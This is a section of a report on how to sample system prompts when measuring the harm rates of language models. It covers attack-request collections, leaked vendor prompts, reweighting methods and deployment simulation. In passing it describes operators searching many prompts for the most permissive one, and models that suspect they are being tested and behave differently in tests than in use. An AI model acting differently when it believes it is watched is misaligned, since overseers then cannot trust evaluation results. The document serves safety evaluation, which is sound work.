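### Two frames for the same attacks

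Park and colleagues' results show how much the choice of frame can matter. Llama-2-7B's mean harm rate was 52% under the 15 role prompts. With the same 50 attack requests, its mean rate under the five personality prompts was 28% (14% for Openness, 58% for Conscientiousness, 16% for Extraversion, 10% for Agreeableness and 44% for Neuroticism). An evaluator who used only the personality prompts would have reported about half the harm rate of one who used only the role prompts.

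Because there are only five personality prompts, some of this 23-point difference could be due to chance. A t-test that treats both sets as random samples gives a p-value of about 0.07. On Llama-2-13B the means are closer, at 20% and 25%. Neither set was sampled from the system prompts that operators write. Park and colleagues chose the personalities as a controlled way to vary the model's state, and they warn against treating them as a standard basis for the states that occur in deployment. They do not specify which system prompts an evaluation should include.

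The filters that produced the 51 eligible role prompts also narrowed the frame. Besides the exclusions mentioned earlier, Park and colleagues removed prompts that referred to uploaded files and those with harmful or borderline content. These rules make the experiment cleaner, but they could exclude a bank's system prompt, which usually names the bank, and a companion app's, which may contain borderline content. Removing borderline prompts probably also lowers the mean harm rate, although this can't be confirmed from the data.

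The collection that requests are drawn from can matter even more. When Park and colleagues replaced the 50 requests with those from two other collections, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, 7B's harm rate was 0% in the default condition and under all five personalities. They used a cruder judge for these tests, which counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as harmful. That judge wrongly flagged 53% of harmless responses in the validation set, so its errors are unlikely to explain the 0% rates. An evaluator who had started with either collection would have concluded that personality prompts made no difference to 7B's safety.

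### What deployed system prompts contain

A better sampling frame would start from prompts in actual products. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analyzed 407 files from 62 vendors. The files come from four community collections of system prompts that people extracted from products, reconstructed, or copied from official publications. Of these files, 66 fall into 29 clusters of near-duplicates, so counting each cluster once leaves 370 distinct documents.

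These prompts are far longer than Park and colleagues' role prompts, which range from 50 to 136 words. Chat assistants' prompts average 5,630 words and coding agents' 3,878. Even the prompts of assistants with a narrow function average 1,368 words, ten times the length of the longest role prompt. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words in the deployed prompts to instructions about tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy, whereas the role prompts contain little beyond the description of a role. A random-effects model fitted to the role prompts therefore provides no evidence about how thousands of words of tool instructions affect harm rates.

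Official publications also do not reliably give the full text of a system prompt. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues paired the system prompt that Anthropic published with a leaked version.

| Average of five pairs | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

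Multiplying the averages gives roughly 1,800 words of safety text in the leaked prompts and 1,100 in the published ones, though the leaked prompts also contain much more other material. An evaluator who tested only the published versions would be testing the model without most of its tool instructions.

Patsakis and colleagues couldn't verify most of the files, which may be incomplete, reconstructed or altered. All five pairs of leaked and published text come from one company. In four of them, the leaked file contained 76% to 94% of the published text's five-word sequences, and in the fifth it contained 38%. In a small check, the classifier was right about 35 of 48 passages. The study examined only text, so it doesn't show whether these differences change how a model behaves.

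The collection would also have other gaps as a sampling frame. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files, probably because collectors pursue well-known products. The prompt for a dentist's booking assistant is unlikely to appear. Some vendors also reuse each other's text. For example, the coding tool RooCode is a public offshoot of another, Cline, and more than half of the five-word sequences in its prompt also appear in Cline's. Treating every file as an independent draw would overstate the number of independent prompts and give the most weight to the most heavily collected companies.

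### Why a large sample doesn't help

A developer might hope that enough prompts would make up for a poor selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample mean, however the sample came about:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation across the population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. For system prompts, it is the correlation between a prompt's harm rate and whether the prompt is in the sample (1 if it is, 0 if not). Unlike self-selection, random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, and even closer when the population is larger.

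Meng applied the formula to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference, with a ρ of about −0.005. At that ρ, reports from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Meng warns that more data with this kind of bias makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

Suppose 100,000 system prompts are in use, and operators volunteer 10,000 of them for testing. Suppose also that careful operators are more willing to volunteer, making ρ −0.05. If harm rates vary as much as 13B's did across the role prompts, the error is −0.05 × √(0.9/0.1) × 15.8, or −2.4 points. A random sample of 44 prompts would typically be as accurate. The developer would calculate a standard error of about 0.16 points, so the estimate would be about 15 standard errors too low.

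A correlation of −0.05 here means that the volunteered prompts have a mean harm rate only 2.6 points lower than the rest. Multiplying that difference by 90%, the share of prompts that nobody volunteered, gives the same 2.4 points, because Meng's formula and the frame error formula express the same quantity.

A developer can't calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every prompt in it has the value 1 for inclusion. Meng could calculate the correlation only after the election, when the true result was known. A developer could similarly compare each model's test results with its harm rate after release, and use past errors to judge how far off the next test might be. Meng also advises giving small, high-quality datasets far more weight than their size suggests. In the example, 100 randomly chosen prompts would have a standard error of 1.6 points, smaller than the error from all 10,000 volunteered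 prompts.

### Reweighting by type of prompt

If the sample has the wrong mix of prompts but includes every type, post-stratification can correct the mix. The analyst calculates the mean harm rate for each type and weights it by that type's share of the target population:

post-stratified mean = Σ (population share of type × mean rate of type)

One example uses the earlier split of the role prompts into eight technical jobs (13.5% on 13B) and seven other roles (37.1%). The next table shows the results for both models under three possible mixes of these two groups, with standard errors in parentheses.

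| Technical share of the population | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-7B | Effective number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.9% (2.0) | 54.9% (7.0) | 9.7 |
| 53%, as in the sample | 24.5% (3.1) | 51.7% (6.1) | 15 |
| 10% | 34.8% (5.6) | 48.0% (8.7) | 8.6 |

For 13B, the estimate more than doubles as the technical share falls from 90% to 10%. For 7B, the estimate falls slightly, because the technical roles are the more harmful group on that model. This grouping came from looking at 13B's results, which the standard errors don't account for. A developer should define the types before seeing any results and choose ones whose shares in the population can be measured. If the types don't predict harm, reweighting doesn't remove the bias and makes the estimate noisier.

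The last column measures the cost of uneven weights. If the weights of individual prompts add up to 1, the effective number of prompts is

1/Σ(weight²)

When technical roles make up 10% of the population, each of the eight technical roles gets a weight of 0.0125 and each of the other seven roles gets 0.129. The 15 prompts are then about as informative as 8.6 equally weighted ones. This calculation assumes that every prompt's rate is equally variable. On 13B, the rates for technical roles vary much less than the others, so a population with 90% technical roles has a low standard error despite its uneven weights.

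Weights by conversation can be far more uneven than weights by type. If one of the 15 role prompts accounts for half of all conversations and the other 14 share the rest equally, the effective number of prompts falls to 3.7. 13B's weighted mean is then 43% if the popular prompt is Philosophy Tutor and 15% if it is Performance Engineer.

The choice of weights depends on the question. Weighting system prompts equally estimates the average harm rate across operators' products, which matters when approving new customers. Weighting them by number of conversations estimates the harm rate users experience. If the test consists entirely of attack requests, each prompt should instead be weighted by the number of attacks its product receives, because some products attract more attacks than others. The result estimates the share of real attacks that succeed.

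A developer who knows each product's traffic before the test can avoid losing much of the precision that unequal weights would take away, by using traffic to choose which products to test. The usual approach is to always include the largest products and draw the rest with probability proportional to their traffic. The largest products then contribute no error from the selection of prompts, and the others can have equal weights.

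### What weighting cannot repair

Post-stratification requires a harm rate for every type, so it can't account for a type that the sample lacks. An analyst can merge companion apps with games, but this assumes that their harm rates are the same. A mixed model with a random effect for type can forecast the harm rate for a missing type, but only by assuming that the missing type is exchangeable with the tested ones. The check described earlier, which removes whole families of prompts, gives some idea of how well that assumption has worked so far. The bounds for an incomplete frame require no such assumption.

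Some operators want a permissive model and will look for a system prompt that produces one. Suppose an operator tries several role prompts and keeps the one with the highest harm rate. Under the distribution fitted to 13B's results, the median harm rate is 22% for a single prompt, 50% for the most harmful of ten, and about 70% for the most harmful of 100. The 70% figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. An operator who revised each prompt after seeing the last result could find one with an even higher harm rate.

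If 2% of operators searched through 100 prompts for a permissive one, the mean over all prompts would rise by less than a percentage point. But if their products attracted 20% of all attack requests, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 24.5% to about 34%. Reweighting by type wouldn't correct for this, because a creative-writing prompt chosen for its permissiveness may look like any other creative-writing prompt. The developer needs another test that searches for dangerous prompts as such an operator would, and should report its result separately from the average.

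The estimate can also be biased if the model saw the test prompts during training. This could happen with Park and colleagues' role prompts, which come from a widely used public collection, or with the prompts that Anthropic publishes. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring What Matters* that public benchmarks may have the same problem. A model could be unusually safe or unusually unsafe under a familiar prompt, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious. One check is to write new prompts of the same types, keep them private, and compare their harm rates with those of the public prompts.

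Recent models also often suspect they are being tested, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If this suspicion changes their behavior, it can bias the measured harm rate under every tested prompt at once.

Even a perfectly representative sample of system prompts becomes outdated as developers revise them. Patsakis and colleagues traced the system prompts that Anthropic published for its Sonnet models through 12 releases. On average, each new release added and removed a combined total of about 1,300 words. The leaked versions appear to change more than ten times as much, but the researchers attribute this to inconsistencies in the leaks rather than to real changes.

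The mix of products can also change. In the earlier invented example, growth in companion apps could push the mean harm rate over the 5% limit even if the model and every prompt stayed the same. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, that tests before release can't account for such real-world dynamics and that developers also need to measure systems in use. They describe how to detect drift and how often to check for it as open problems.

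### Synthetic prompts and samples from real use

A language model can write any number of system prompts, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did for Jones and colleagues' study of rare behaviors. Synthetic prompts raise no privacy concerns, and the developer can request any mix of industries, lengths and tools. However, the model is then the sampling frame, so random draws from it support conclusions only about the prompts it would write, which may be tidier and more alike than those of real operators.

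A developer who has access to customers' prompts but can't let researchers read them could combine real and synthetic text. An automated system would rewrite every prompt, replacing names and confidential details, and researchers would test the rewritten versions. Rewriting may change the harm rate, as GPT-4o's paraphrases of the personality prompts did. To correct for this, the developer could also test a random selection of the originals in a secure system that releases only the labels:

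estimate = mean of all rewritten prompts + average of (original − rewritten) for the selected pairs

If the developer tests 30 originals and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correction has a standard error of 1.8 points. Using the 30 originals alone would give a standard error of at least 2.9 points if harm rates vary as much as 13B's. If the rewritten versions' harm rates are poor predictors of the originals', the combined estimate can be worse than one from the originals alone.

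OpenAI has gone further by sampling from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start with de-identified conversations from an earlier model's deployment. They keep the opening of each conversation and have the new model write the next response. If the sample includes conversations from operators' products, it also includes their system prompts in proportion to use, along with real user requests, so the developer needs no separate weights.

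*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a study of GPT-5.4 in which the method predicted whether types of undesired behavior would become more or less common after release. For behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a baseline of deliberately challenging prompts. Predicting the direction is easier than estimating the rate, but a developer needs the rate itself to compare with a limit.

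OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a new part of the company's safety review before release. OpenAI acknowledges that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it complements other tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Conversations in which the model uses tools are the hardest to simulate, because the next response depends on files and online services that may have changed since the original conversation. The long, tool-heavy system prompts in Patsakis and colleagues' collection come from products that involve such conversations.

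Past conversations are still an incomplete frame for a new model, which may attract customers that the old one didn't have. If 5% of future conversations are in new kinds of product, and the simulation gives a harm rate of 2% for the rest, the bounds on the overall rate are 1.9% and 6.9%. Outside evaluators face a larger gap because they generally can't get private conversations. OpenAI has examined whether these evaluators could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations. People who agree to have their conversations published may use a chatbot differently from those who don't.

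Developers can also directly measure the gap between tests and use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. The tests made all six look less safe than they were in use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. If the gap came from how the models interpreted the tests, reweighting the system prompts couldn't have removed it.

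An operator can avoid generalizing across prompts by testing the finished product. Goh and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency recommend this approach and tried it on two public chatbots. They tested each chatbot as a whole, including its system prompt, document search and safety filters, using 1,600 basic requests and 33,600 harder ones made by applying attack templates to the basic set. If 2% of responses to 1,600 requests were harmful, the 95% interval for that product's rate would run from about 1.3% to 2.7%, treating the requests as a random sample. Predicting an untested prompt's rate from 13B's role prompts gives a much wider range, from 4% to 65%.

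Testing each product requires the operator's time and cooperation, and an operator looking for a permissive prompt has little reason to cooperate. Goh and colleagues also caution that such tests should complement the model developer's own evaluations, not replace them. They advise repeating the tests periodically after launch, since a result applies only to the version the operator tested.
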